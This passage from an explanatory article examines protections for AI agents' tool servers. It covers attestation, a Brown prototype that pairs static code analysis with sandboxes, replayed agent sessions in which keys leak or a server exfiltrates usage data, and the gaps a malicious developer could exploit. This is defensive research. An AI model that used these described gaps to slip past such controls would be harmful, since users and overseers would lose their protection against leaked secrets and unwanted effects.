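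However, the hash identifies a compiled program, while the analysis covers its source code. To connect the two, somebody has to compile the same source and get a byte-for-byte identical file. Even a build time stored in the file would change the hash. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 programs that run in TEEs and could reproduce the measurement for only 10. Three of those required information that the developers hadn't published. Another 88 programs lacked either source code or a reference for comparison. These weren't a sample of tool servers, but their developers had chosen technology that depends on attestation, so ordinary tool servers are unlikely to do better.

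Wilde and colleagues also mention a proposal called *attestable builds*, in which a TEE compiles the program and signs a record of the result. If the TEE also ran the analysis, a company could in principle prove that a synopsis matched its program without publishing the code.

A signed statement about a server is easier to provide but proves less. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) describes a product from Enclawed that uses such statements to identify a server and specify how sensitive the data it handles may be. The client checks the signature before the first call and lets the agent use only approved tools. The statement includes a version number but no hash of the code, so it shows who vouches for the server but not what code the server is running.

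The Brown prototype doesn't include attestation. Its tests assume that the server runs the analysed code.

### Six recorded sessions

The prototype consists of an analyser, a sandbox library and a modified client, and works with tool servers written in Rust. Adam and colleagues tried it on `developer`, a third-party MCP server for AI programming environments. The analysis found the usage report they had added and a weakness in the original code, which put no limit on where `write_file` could write. Another tool on the server, `workflow`, only produces a plan and has no outside effects, so a client could allow it under any policy.

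The researchers then tested three scenarios, each in a version that the user wanted and a harmful version:

- **Saving a key:** The user asks the agent to save an access key in the project's `.env` file and add instructions to `.bashrc`. In the harmful version, the model guesses the wrong folder for the key.
- **Sensitive code:** The user works on an open-source library and a proprietary application through the same server. In the harmful version, the server sends usage data to an outside network.
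- **Publishing a project:** The agent copies an `.env` file from another project and later publishes the new project on GitHub. In the harmful version, the file contains an access key.

They recorded sessions with two of Anthropic's Haiku models and replayed them under four kinds of protection:

| Protection | Wanted sessions allowed (of 3) | Harmful sessions blocked (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 |
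| One fixed sandbox around the server | 2 | 1 |
| Code analysis alone | 2 | 3 |
| Code analysis and small sandboxes | 3 | 3 |

The fixed sandbox blocked the change to `.bashrc` that the user had asked for, and it let out the usage data and the access key. Code analysis alone blocked all file writes in the first scenario, because it couldn't determine where they would go. The full design allowed the change to `.bashrc` for that request only. When the agent published the project, the full design could either cut off the network or hide `.env` from the command. Hiding `.env` would let the agent publish everything else.

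This is a perfect score, but on very little evidence. If the three harmful sessions were a random sample, blocking all of them would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 63%, at 95% confidence:

(1 − 0.63)³ ≈ 0.05

The designers chose the scenarios and added one of the harmful effects themselves, so the test cases weren't a random sample. The agent in a recorded session also can't respond to a refusal, so the test doesn't show whether it would have found another way to do the same thing. Adam and colleagues call the results preliminary and don't report how much the protection slows a tool down or how long a developer needs to add the sandboxes.

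### Developers, code and policy

The design depends on developers changing their tools. Clients will refuse some calls to unchanged tools, which gives developers a reason to cooperate. But if too many tools stop working, users may turn the protection off.

The design is meant to handle negligent or confused developers, and it doesn't cover tampering with the compiled program or the machine. A malicious developer could look for gaps in the analysis, which builds on an existing tool called Paralegal. Adam, Zech and colleagues (2025), in *Paralegal*, say that the tool should find every real dependency between values in Rust code that avoids the language's `unsafe` features, which bypass some of the compiler's checks. It can miss dependencies that pass through unsafe code or an outside system. For example, if a program writes data to a file and later reopens the file by name, Paralegal doesn't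 connect the two operations.

Adam, Zech and colleagues advise developers to investigate Paralegal's warnings but not to treat a clean result as proof that a program is secure. The Brown design, however, relies on clean results when it allows a call. Rejecting code that makes system calls directly should close some of the gaps, but it would also wrongly block more calls. Even then, the design still seems better suited to catching mistakes than to stopping a determined attacker.

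The analysis also needs the source code, which the maker of a proprietary tool may not want to share. Few tool servers are written in Rust. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) counted 76 Rust servers, or 0.9% of the total, compared with 55.0% in JavaScript and 38.3% in Python. Adam and colleagues acknowledge that a reliable analysis is much harder in those languages and would probably reject more harmless calls.

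The programming language can greatly affect what static analysis detects. In *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026), a different static analyser flagged both deliberately vulnerable Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript ones. Monitoring the servers as they ran flagged all nine.

Finally, the design assumes the policy is correct. In the tests, a stand-in supplied a suitable policy for every prompt. In the GitHub scenario, the policy has to reflect that `.env` contains a secret. Otherwise, the agent can publish the key even if the analysis and the sandboxes work perfectly.

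Adam and colleagues suggest that a language model could write policies from the user's request, using the synopsis as a guide. That would save work, but the model could misjudge what the user wants. It may also be unclear whose wishes the policy should reflect. If Ana tells an agent to read her email and carry out the tasks in it, some of the instructions come from other people, who shouldn't automatically get her permissions.

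### Stopping an effect as it happens

In the Brown design, a permitted write changes the real file immediately, and a forbidden write fails when the tool attempts it. Ana therefore has no list of changes to review or commit, unlike in a trial run.

This can control network messages, which an overlay doesn't capture. But the policy covers only what its rules mention. If the model mistakenly replaces `tests.py` with an empty file, the policy allows the write because the path is permitted, and Ana loses her tests. A trial run would at least have listed the file as changed.

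The sandbox can also refuse an operation too late to prevent all of a tool's effects. For example, `write_file` sends its usage report before writing the file, so the report has already gone out when the sandbox refuses a write to `.bashrc`.

The prototype uses a trial run for shell commands and other programs that a tool starts, because the analysis of the tool's Rust code can't follow them. It runs these programs under try and checks the captured file changes against the policy when they exit, so no person has to review them. Network requests can't be held until the program exits, so a proxy restricts them to approved domains while it runs. The proxy can't distinguish between requests to the same domain, such as reading a social media post and publishing one.

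Adam and colleagues suggest treating all the tool calls that follow from one prompt as a single transaction, so that either all their changes take effect or none do. The system would have to hold back the changes until the last call had passed, as in a trial run, or undo the earlier changes if a later call was refused, as Planarian does.
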